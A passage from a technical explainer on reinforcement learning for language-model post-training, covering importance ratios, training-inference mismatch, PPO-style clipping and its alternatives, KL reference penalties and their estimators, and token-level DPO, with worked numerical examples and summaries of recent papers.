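
This is REINFORCE with each token weighted by its own ratio. The gradient is less accurate than the objective. Halving the gap between the policies cuts the error in the objective to about a quarter, but the error in the gradient only to about half.

With the uniform rollout policy, token-level correction gives −0.12 for the first logit, which is worse than the −0.2 without any correction. The first ratio corrects how often B comes first but not what follows it. The rollout policy follows an initial B with another B only half the time, so B appears to be worth 1 instead of 1.5. (Token ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 are well outside the range where the approximation should hold.)

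Token ratios also don't correct for how often the rollout policy reaches each state. For the logit of A after A, they give 0.125 instead of 0.15, because the rollout policy starts with A too rarely. *EPIC* (2026) describes CTPO, a method that uses the product of all ratios up to the current token. The product would give the correct 0.15 for this logit but leave the first logit at −0.12.

Zheng and colleagues split the token ratio into a factor for the mismatch between the generating and training software and a factor for *staleness*, the change in the policy since it generated the response. Suppose the generating software gave a token a probability of 0.50, the training software gave it 0.51 with the same parameters, and later updates raised this to 0.561. The mismatch factor is 0.51/0.50 = 1.02, the staleness factor is 0.561/0.51 = 1.10, and the token ratio is their product, 1.122.

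The experiments tested the theory on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, in runs that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. The model trained on 4,096 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and wrote up to 32,768 tokens per response. To create a large mismatch, the experiments used 8-bit numbers for generating text and 16-bit numbers for training.

With one update per batch, the ratio corrects only for the software mismatch. Training with the ratio was the most stable and scored highest, while training without it soon collapsed. Dividing each response's loss by its length, which is inconsistent with the approximation, kept training stable but lowered the score. Zheng and colleagues conclude that only objectives consistent with the approximation improve both stability and scores.

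With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early unless it used both clipping, which the section on PPO below explains, and *routing replay*. Routing replay makes the model use the same experts during the updates as before them. The version that replays the experts chosen by the training software did better with two updates per batch, while the version that replays those chosen by the generating software did better with four and eight.

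The drawback of replay is that it trains a policy with imposed experts rather than the one the model would follow by itself. With one update per batch, replay reduced the mismatch but did not raise the score. An earlier study found a benefit in that setting, but its mismatch was milder and its runs were shorter. Once training was stable, runs with one and several updates per batch reached similar peak scores.

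### How wrong the approximation can be

The *performance difference identity*, which researchers usually credit to Kakade and Langford (2002), gives the exact change in expected return between an old policy π and a new policy π′:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[Σ_t A_π(s_t, a_t)], with trajectories from π′

Here A_π is the advantage under the old policy. For text, the identity holds because the advantages of a response's tokens sum to R(x, y) − V_π(x). In the two-token example, suppose the new policy always writes BB. The two tokens have advantages of 0.6 and 0.5, which sum to 1.1, the difference between the new policy's return of 2 and the old policy's 0.9.

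Before an update, we have no responses from π′, so we usually take the states from the old policy and use a ratio to correct only the choice of token in each state. The resulting *surrogate* equals the token-level objective above minus a constant. If we raise the probability of B by 0.01 in all three states, the expected return rises by 0.0123 and the surrogate predicts a rise of 0.012. If we raise it by 0.1, the return rises by 0.15 and the surrogate predicts 0.12, so a change ten times as large makes the error 100 times as large.

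The classical bound on this error applies when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ now be the largest KL divergence between the two policies' next-token probabilities in any state. For responses of T tokens,

|error| ≤ T(T − 1)δ

The factor T² arises because differences at each token accumulate in the text that later tokens depend on. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate that the bound is 1,677 when T = 4,096 and δ = 0.0001, which is useless if the reward is at most 1.

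Tighter bounds follow partly from the fact that two probability distributions can differ only by a limited amount. The table gives these bounds for 4,096 tokens. The last column also uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one event.

| Bound | Growth with length | From KL divergence alone | With total variation as well |
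|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Pinsker-Marginal | T^1.5 | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The bottom row assumes that the KL divergence over the whole response is only 0.01, so nearly all tokens must differ much less than the worst one. If every token differed by the full 0.0001, the mixed bound from KL divergence would be about 52, and the best KL bound would be 35.

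Li and colleagues describe their guarantee as non-vacuous, but even 4.1 exceeds the maximum reward. In the same illustration, the total variation distance between the policies' responses is 0.05, so the expected reward can change by at most 0.05. The bound on the error is about 80 times larger than that, so in practice we cannot use it to determine whether an update helped.

Li and colleagues' method, Trust Region Masking, discards a whole response if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. The proof requires the divergence to be within this threshold in every state the rollout policy can reach, but when that is true, masking discards nothing. The researchers acknowledge this and give masking two other purposes. The share of responses it accepts can be used to test whether the condition holds, and discarding the worst responses makes the gradient less noisy.

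Masking also discards long responses more often than short ones. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold at random, masking discards 4% of 400-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token responses. Li and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length.

In the paper's experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, masking kept training stable, while PPO's clipping made it less stable. The per-token threshold that worked was 0.05, which is 500 times the value in the illustration, so the results support masking as a practical method but do not test the guarantee.

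### TRPO and PPO

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits the approximation error by restricting the size of each update. It maximises the surrogate while keeping the KL divergence between the old and new policies within a set limit, which defines the *trust region*. Enforcing this limit requires second-order methods, which use the curvature of the objective. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes these methods as too computationally demanding for large models.

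PPO replaces the limit with a simpler rule. For each token, it maximises

min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t)

where clip moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2, and the gradient has the following effects:

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raises the probability | Raises the probability | None |
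| Negative | None | Lowers the probability | Lowers the probability |

In the two-token example, an initial B has a probability of 0.4 and a positive advantage. PPO raises this probability until it passes 0.48, then stops. If updates for other tokens have pushed the probability below 0.32, PPO still raises it, because those updates moved it in the wrong direction. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, apart from differences caused by software mismatch, so clipping has no effect.

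Clipping does not strictly enforce a trust region. It removes a clipped token's own gradient, but the probabilities of all tokens depend on the same parameters, so gradients from other tokens can still move the clipped token's ratio further outside the clipping range.

The ratio is also a crude measure of how much the policy has changed. A token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 has a ratio of 2, though the increase is only 0.001. A fall from 0.9 to 0.75 is 150 times as large, but its ratio of about 0.83 stays within the clipping range. Lambert warns that clipping can therefore stop a model from learning rare but important reasoning steps. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an alternative, DPPO, that tests how far the whole next-token distribution has moved.

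Clipping also introduces bias, according to *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026). Suppose a token's ratio is above the clipping limit of 1.2, its true advantage is zero, and noise makes the estimated advantage +1 or −1 with equal probability. PPO effectively treats the positive estimates as zero and keeps the negative ones, so the average advantage used in the update is −0.5 instead of 0.

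Software mismatch can make this asymmetry dangerous. If the generating software gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. With a negative advantage, PPO applies the full weight of 900 even though the policy has not changed. (Li and colleagues make this point, but their example reverses the two probabilities.) This problem may explain why clipping hurt in Li and colleagues' experiments and helped in those of Zheng and colleagues, who applied the clipping test only to the staleness factor and capped the full ratio at 5.

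### Other ways to limit the ratio

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

(ρ_1 × ρ_2 × ... × ρ_T)^(1/T)

For 1,000 token ratios of 1.01, the geometric mean is 1.01, while the product is about 21,000. GSPO clips the geometric mean as PPO clips token ratios, so it keeps or drops a whole response. Lambert's rationale is that the correction should cover the whole response because the reward does. But weighting by the geometric mean, unlike weighting by the product, does not give the correct average. The geometric mean also barely reflects local changes. If one token ratio is 3 and the other 999 are 1, it is 1.001.

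Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) clips each token's importance weight but keeps every token's gradient. *Truncated importance sampling* caps the weight but sets no lower limit. The table compares the weights on ∇log π_θ, leaving out the advantage, with a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 and a cap of 2 for truncation.

| Token ratio | Advantage | Exact | PPO | CISPO | Truncated |
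|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Positive | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 | Negative | 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 |

CISPO keeps learning from a rare token after its probability has risen by more than 20%, but nothing in the algorithm limits how far the policy moves. Zheng and colleagues argue that the lack of a limit can make training unstable. Their evidence is indirect, because they removed clipping from their own algorithm and did not run CISPO.

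### Where the software mismatch arises

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the probabilities that the training and inference programs gave to the same tokens. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the differences were small and consistent with rounding. A mixture-of-experts model also had occasional very large differences, which were more common when the programs chose different experts in more layers.

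They found that the mismatch is easiest to describe in terms of odds. The odds of a token with probability p are p/(1 − p). If the training software gives a token probability p and odds k times those from the generating software, the importance ratio is

p + (1 − p)k

With k = 2, the ratio is 1.9 for p = 0.1 but only 1.1 for p = 0.9. The distribution of k hardly depended on p, so a fixed cap on the ratio mostly affects tokens to which the model assigns low probability, even though the discrepancy caused by the software is no larger for them than for other tokens.

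Exact correction of each token was too noisy in the mixture-of-experts model. The bound on the gradient estimate's error was more than twenty times as large as with no correction, and ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in the ratios. Yu and colleagues therefore propose calibrated importance sampling (CIS), which caps only large ratios, at about 1 + 2.3(1 − p), or 3.07 for p = 0.1 and 1.23 for p = 0.9.

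They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, over three runs per method.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncated token ratio | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
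| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| Whole-response masking | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| FP16, a more precise 16-bit format | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS has the highest average on every model, but the ranking of the other methods changes from model to model. GSPO is the worst on the first model and among the better methods on the other two. Many of the differences are similar in size to the variation between runs.

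Training without correction improved all three models here, whereas it collapsed in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues. GSM8K solutions are fairly short, which may explain the difference. The placement of the cap also matters. On the first model, a fixed cap of 1.13 affected about as many tokens as CIS did, but accuracy fell to 8.9%.

### Which policy should improve

Corrections for mismatch usually aim to improve the policy as the training software computes it. Users get the policy that the generating software runs. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, argue that training should improve the second one. With π for the policy in the training software, μ for the policy in the generating software, and k for the number of updates so far, they write

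J(μ_{k+1}) − J(μ_k) = [J(μ_{k+1}) − J(π_{k+1})] + [J(π_{k+1}) − J(π_k)] + [J(π_k) − J(μ_k)]

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 60% to 62% in the training software but lowers it from 59% to 57% in the generating software. The three terms are then −5, +2 and +1 points, which sum to −2. Standard training optimises only the middle term.

Their method first makes an update with a truncated ratio relative to μ. It then loads the new parameters into the generating software, samples some validation responses, and undoes the update if the first term, estimated from those responses, is clearly negative. With 8-bit generation, the method raised the average score of Qwen3-4B on five mathematics benchmarks to 66.7%, compared with 64.4% for GRPO. The truncated ratio alone gave 65.4%, and the acceptance test alone gave 62.8%.

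Undoing updates at random did not prevent collapse, even though it undid more of them (67%) than the acceptance test did (53.5%). The test therefore seems to detect harmful updates. Liang and colleagues do not guarantee that accepted updates help, because the test relies on a rough estimate. The method already scores responses from the new policy, so one could also compare their average reward with the previous policy's, but that comparison would be noisy with a small validation batch.

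Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, train the model to reduce the mismatch itself. They subtract from each token's advantage the absolute difference between the two programs' probabilities for that token. Penalising every difference prevented collapse but slowed early learning and lowered the final score. Penalising only differences above a threshold worked better, unless the threshold was too high. They suggest that the same approach could prepare a model to run on software that is cheaper to run than the software used in training. This would matter to developers who compress a model after training, because users then get a policy that is neither π nor μ.

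### Are the elaborate losses necessary?

In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) removed the ratios and clipping from GRPO but kept its group-relative advantages and reference penalty. They trained three small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with responses of at most 512 tokens. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage.

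| Model | English maths, GRPO | English maths, simplified | Chinese maths, GRPO | Chinese maths, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 25.6 | 26.5 | 51.4 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 37.3 | 38.3 | 65.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 20.1 | 20.2 | 30.1 | 26.6 |

The simplified loss was slightly better on the English tests. On the Chinese tests, it was better for both Qwen models and worse for Llama. Carrino and colleagues conclude that clipping and policy ratios are unnecessary for improving mathematical reasoning.

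But their formula uses responses sampled from the current policy, so every ratio is 1 apart from software mismatch, and clipping has no effect. Zheng and colleagues also found that, with one update per batch, basic REINFORCE worked best if it corrected for the mismatch. They needed clipping only when they reused responses. A developer who trains a small model on fresh, short responses can probably do without these parts, but the experiment doesn't justify dropping them from a system that makes eight updates per batch on long responses.

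### What convergence results for PPO assume

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu et al., 2026) analyses PPO with a critic, clipping and several updates per batch. Under the paper's conditions, the average squared gradient of J and the critic's error both become small. However, a poor policy can also have a small gradient. In the two-token example, a policy that writes AA 99.8% of the time has a gradient close to zero, although its return is about 1 and the maximum is 2.

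The main result assumes the following:

- The expected return is a smooth function of θ, and advantage estimates are bounded.
- The critic can represent the true values exactly, and its training problem has a well-behaved minimum near its current parameters.
- The KL divergence from the rollout policy stays within a set budget, on average over states, during all updates on a batch.
- Every relevant action has at least some minimum probability.
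- The number of possible trajectories is finite.

Language models satisfy the last condition because responses have a length limit, but the bound is still not useful because one of its error terms becomes small only when the batch is large compared with the number of possible trajectories. No feasible batch is that large, even for the 24-token continuations of Ziegler and colleagues.

The same term contains the square of the largest possible importance ratio, which is generally limited to one divided by the minimum probability of an action. If all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens had to meet that minimum, the minimum could be no higher than 1/50,257, and the square of the limit would be at least 2.5 billion.

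A second version of the theorem replaces the number of trajectories with the number of states, and requires a critic that stores a separate value for each state. This helps when many trajectories share states, but in text the number of states also grows exponentially with length. Su and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover PPO with unrestricted neural networks.

The analysis also suggests that a narrower clipping range may not always be safer. For a fixed KL budget, the upper bound on the error from clipping grows roughly with 1/ε², because a narrower range discards more of the gradient. The actual error need not grow in the same way.

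## The penalty for moving away from the reference model

Clipping limits how far PPO moves the policy on one batch of responses, but over thousands of batches the policy can still move any distance. The reference penalty puts a price on the total distance. Training then maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ || π_ref), with y from π_θ

where β is the price per unit of KL divergence. For one prompt, the divergence is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities:

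KL(π_θ || π_ref) = E[log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))], with y from π_θ

The average is over the policy's own responses, so the penalty is large when the policy often writes responses that the reference model rarely writes. If the policy always writes the same response, and the reference model gives that response a probability of 0.3, the penalty is log(1/0.3) = 1.20. If the probability is one in a million, the penalty is 13.8.

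### The penalty as a token reward

Both probabilities are products over tokens, so the log-ratio of a response is a sum:

log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = Σ_t log(π_θ(y_t|x, y_1 ... y_{t−1}) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_1 ... y_{t−1}))

A program can therefore give every token a reward of −β times its log-ratio. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this is the usual arrangement, with the reward model's score added at the end.

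Suppose β = 1 and training has lowered the probability of an initial A in the two-token example from 0.6 to 0.325. An initial B now has a probability of 0.675 instead of 0.4, so it gets a penalty of log(0.675/0.4) = 0.52. An initial A gets a bonus of log(0.6/0.325) = 0.61. The average is still a penalty of 0.15, because B is now more common than A.

These rewards change whenever the policy does, unlike the rewards of an ordinary MDP. An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions has a best policy that always makes the same choice in a given state, such as always writing BB, but with the penalty the best policy remains random.

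### The optimal policy

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

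R(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective turns it, for any policy π, into

E[R] − β KL(π || π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*)

The policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the unique maximiser.

With β = 1 and the starting policy as the reference model, the two-token example gives:

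| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref × e^R | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.238 |
| AB | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.087 |
| BA | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| BB | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.646 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 3.432 | 1 |

The expected reward rises from 0.9 to 1.53 at a KL divergence of 0.30, so the objective is 1.53 − 0.30 = 1.23, which equals log Z. A policy that always wrote BB would score 2 − 1.20 = 0.80, less than the 0.9 that the unchanged reference model scores.

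At the optimum, every response has the same reward after the penalty, so shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. This reward is 2 − 0.77 = 1.23 for BB and 1 + 0.23 = 1.23 for AA. AB and BA have equal rewards and keep their original ratio of three to one.

A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. The expected reward at the optimum is 1.04 for β = 5 and 1.84 for β = 0.5, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy produces BB almost every time. The optimal policy depends on R and β only through the ratio R/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect on it as halving β. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt still leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it multiplies Z(x) and every term in its sum by the same factor, which cancels when each term is divided by Z(x).

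### The same optimum, one token at a time

Nobody can compute Z(x) for real responses by listing them all. But the token-level formulation breaks the problem into small ones, each with the same form as the problem just solved. Let V*(s) be the best achievable value of future rewards minus future penalties from state s, with V* = 0 once the response has ended. Choosing one token is then a one-step problem in which the "reward" for token a is r(s, a) + V*(s′), where s′ is the text with a added. The best value of a one-step problem is β log Z, so

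V*(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp((r(s, a) + V*(s′))/β)

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s))/β)

The equation for V* is the *soft Bellman equation*. An ordinary Bellman equation for the best policy takes the maximum over actions, whereas this one uses a smooth function whose value lies between the maximum and the reference model's average.

In the example, one starts from the second token:

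- After an initial A, V* = log(0.5e¹ + 0.5e⁰) = 0.62. The average return there is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.
- After an initial B, V* = log(0.25e⁰ + 0.75e²) = 1.76, between 1.5 and 2.
- At the prompt, V* = log(0.6e^0.62 + 0.4e^1.76) = 1.23, which is log Z again.

The optimal policy writes A first with probability 0.6 × e^(0.62 − 1.23) = 0.325. It follows an A with another A 73.1% of the time and a B with another B 95.7% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities of the first and second letters gives 0.238 for AA and 0.646 for BB, as before.

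### Direct preference optimisation with tokens as actions

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula for π* in reverse. The reward of a response equals its scaled log-ratio plus β log Z(x), and two responses to the same prompt share the second term. It therefore cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy's own log-ratios can take the place of a reward model's scores:

loss = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

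At the optimum in the example, the log-ratios are 0.77 for BB and −0.23 for AA. They differ by 1, as do the rewards, so the policy implies that people prefer BB 73% of the time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that this derivation does not use states or actions. DPO also trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so it needs no importance ratios.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the same loss from the token-level formulation. Rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives, for each token,

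β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is the true token reward plus a potential-based shaping term with V* as the potential. Along a response, the intermediate values cancel and the log-ratios add up to R(x, y) − V*(x). Two responses to the same prompt share V*(x), so it drops out just as β log Z(x) did. Each token's scaled log-ratio is thus its advantage in the penalised problem. In the example, these are close to the ordinary advantages under the starting policy:

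| Token | Log-ratio at the optimum | Advantage under the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| A first | −0.61 | −0.4 |
| B first | +0.52 | +0.6 |
| A after A | +0.38 | +0.5 |
| B after A | −0.62 | −0.5 |
| A after B | −1.76 | −1.5 |
| B after B | +0.24 | +0.5 |

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this form can represent the preferences produced by any token rewards, so DPO loses no generality by using it. They remark that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because any policy π is optimal for the reward β log(π/π_ref), whether or not that reward reflects what people want.

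In principle, comparisons of whole responses are enough to determine the credit for each token, since they determine π*, which determines the log-ratios. In practice, a dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the credit depends on how the network generalises from those it contains.

The experiments used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and the Reddit summaries mentioned earlier. To examine credit assignment, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a salary negotiation and inserted two errors, changing the offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The DPO model's log-ratios changed at the erroneous tokens and hardly changed at the others. They present this as qualitative evidence, and a few hand-picked examples cannot show how often the log-ratios identify errors.

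A second experiment tested the prediction that, if the log-ratios contain the optimal values, searching for a response with high probability under the DPO model is equivalent to searching for one with high reward and a good probability under the reference model. The experiment used beam search, which looks for high-probability responses by keeping several partial responses and extending the most probable ones. With five beams, win rates against the preferred human-labelled summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 10 to 15% on 256 test prompts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which Rafailov and colleagues attribute to over-optimisation of the learned reward.

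The theory also explains why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less likely. Averaged over the reference model's responses, the log-ratio equals −KL(π_ref || π), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. In the example the average is −0.33, although BB becomes more likely. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before starting DPO, which makes those responses roughly similar to its own, so their average log-ratio has to fall. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, the average showed little trend.

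One proposal is to use DPO on the full transcripts of agents that browse the web, but a search engine's replies are partly random, which would break the derivation's assumption that transitions are deterministic.

### The objective as Bayesian inference

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) accordingly treats π* as a Bayesian posterior. Suppose a judge accepts a response with probability exp(R − 2), which is 1 for BB, 0.37 for AA and 0.14 for AB and BA. (Subtracting 2, the highest reward, keeps the probabilities at or below 1.) The judge accepts 46% of the reference model's responses. Of these, 64.6% are BB and 23.8% are AA, the same proportions as under π*.

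Training with the penalty approximates this posterior using a neural network, which statisticians call variational inference. If we subtract 2 from every reward, the objective is a lower bound on the log-probability that the judge accepts a response, which is log 0.46 = −0.77. The starting policy gives a bound of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and π* gives a bound of −0.77, which equals the log-probability.

This reading explains why a penalty could be useful even with a perfect reward. Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, so a model asked for a story would tell the same one every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from exploiting errors in the reward model. They attribute the collapse to language models having no notion of state, but this cannot be the cause, because the token-level formulation has states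 and its optimal policy without a penalty still writes BB every time.

The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. For example, a developer who wants a model that never swears could choose a target that restricts the reference model to responses without swearing. The developer could then train a policy towards that target, or sample from the reference model and discard any responses that contain swearing. If a trained policy gives disappointing results, the target may have been wrong or the training may have failed to approximate it, and these problems need different fixes.

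Korbak and colleagues also question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without the penalty, and that a method that fits a target distribution without maximising expected reward works about as well as reward maximisation with the penalty. Later work on checkable tasks supports this argument less well than the evidence available in 2022 did, because training without the penalty has produced strong reasoning models on those tasks.

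They acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing β and doesn't explain why expected reward in one set of experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Their account also treats everything the reward model outputs as evidence, including its errors.

### Estimating the penalty

The exact divergence is a sum over all responses, so programs estimate it from samples. John Schulman described three estimators that are now standard. With r = π_ref/π_θ for a sampled token, they are

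K1 = −log r

K2 = ½ (log r)²

K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 is the plain log-ratio. It averages to the right value but is often negative for a single sample, as it is for the initial A above. K3 adds r − 1 to K1. This term averages to zero under the policy, so K3 has the same average as K1, but it is never negative and is usually less noisy. K2 is slightly biased.

A good estimate of the divergence can still give a bad gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain that θ affects the average by changing both the estimate for a given response and how often the policy produces that response. Differentiating the estimate as part of the loss captures only the first effect, while putting it in the reward as a plain number captures only the second.

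For K1 the second effect is the entire gradient:

∇KL(π_θ || π_ref) = E[log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

The derivative of K1 is ∇log π_θ, since the reference model does not depend on θ, and this averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline's term in the gradient does. Including K1 in the loss therefore adds noise to the gradient but, on average, no penalty.

In the example, the expected reward at the optimum for β = 1 has a slope of −0.259 with respect to the logit of an initial A. The penalty must have the same slope for the two to cancel and the policy to stay there.

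| Estimator | Place | Average slope of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | −0.259 |
| K1 | Loss | 0 |
| K3 | Reward | +0.016 |
| K3 | Loss | −0.275 |

Only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. K3 in the loss follows the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref || π_θ), for each token. This also pulls the policy towards the reference model, but leads to a different optimum. In the example, applying the reversed divergence to whole responses would give BB a probability of 0.635 instead of 0.646, and the two worthless responses a combined probability of 0.16 instead of 0.12. K3 in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of the reversed divergence. The two nearly cancel, and in the example the remainder pushes the policy slightly further from the reference model.

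K2 is a biased estimate, but its gradient is correct when the loss applies it to the log-ratio of the whole response. When the loss applies K2 to each token separately, the gradient in the example is −0.249. The missing 0.010 comes from the first token's effect on the second token's penalty, which separate token losses leave out.

All of these choices are in use. InstructGPT's training put the penalty in the reward, while GRPO popularised putting K3 in the loss. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, describes REINFORCE++, which puts a token-level penalty in the reward, and a method from Moonshot's Kimi team that adds K2.

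### What the placement changes in practice

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared K1 and K3 in both places. They used RLOO to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with five fresh samples per problem of at most 1,024 tokens each. A checker supplied the rewards, and β ranged from 0.05 to 1.

K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value of β. K1 in the loss should on average have had the same effect as no penalty, and in some runs it did, but in others the added noise made training unstable. Llama's training was stable at only one of the four values of β. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss.

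Of the two stable options, K1 in the reward scored higher on all the final tests. With β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6.2% on two mathematics tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the advantage was 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on the science questions.

Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the correct gradient, and a further test supports this explanation. Putting an estimator in both the reward and the loss captures both effects of θ, so the gradient is correct even for K3. In a shorter run with β = 0.1, all three set-ups with a correct gradient outperformed the one with K3 only in the loss.

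Another possible explanation is that a set-up may win at a given β because it restrains the policy less, since smaller values of β generally gave better scores. The measurements fit this explanation. The policy trained with K1 in the reward had less randomness and a larger reversed divergence from the reference model, though Shah and colleagues say that these figures do not directly explain the scores. Tang and Munos instead compared methods at equal KL divergence. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama on the same kind of problems with β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient reached about the same reward at any given divergence from the reference model.

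The choice matters more when the two models are far apart. Tang and Munos also trained the eight-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, using only the divergence as the objective. Training with K3 in the loss made little progress, the correct gradient for each token did better, and the gradient for whole responses did better still. A long training run that starts close to its reference model may also end up far from it.

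When responses come from earlier versions of the policy, none of the four set-ups gives the right gradient without further correction. Shah and colleagues tested this case by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown with β = 0.005. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty.

### Checkable tasks

Many recent training runs with checkable rewards leave the penalty out. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the most common reason. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without changing the model much, but a model that learns to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. *DAPO* also uses a rule to check the final answer, so there is no reward model whose errors could be exploited. Leaving out the penalty also saves memory,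 because training no longer needs the reference model.

Without the penalty, *DAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B to 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's own method on the same model. A strong result is therefore possible without the penalty, but it's unclear whether removing it helped, because the paper's step-by-step comparison covers five other changes and not this one. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long outputs, also dropped the penalty, but *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) still gives the penalised objective as the standard one for checkable rewards.

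The experiments with fresh samples favour dropping the penalty. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, training without a penalty did better than any of the four set-ups with β = 0.1. The formula for π* suggests that the optimal policy would still perform well with the penalty. If a correct answer earns 1 and the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 solves it 99.6% of the time. The worse results presumably arise because the penalty hinders training before the policy reaches the optimum, or because the network cannot represent the optimum.

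One reason to keep the penalty is that a checker gives every correct answer the same reward. A policy that produces ten different valid proofs and one that always produces the same valid proof both score 1, so the unpenalised objective ranks them equally. Dymetman shows that the penalty breaks the tie. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. This policy is the closest to the reference model among all policies that are always correct.

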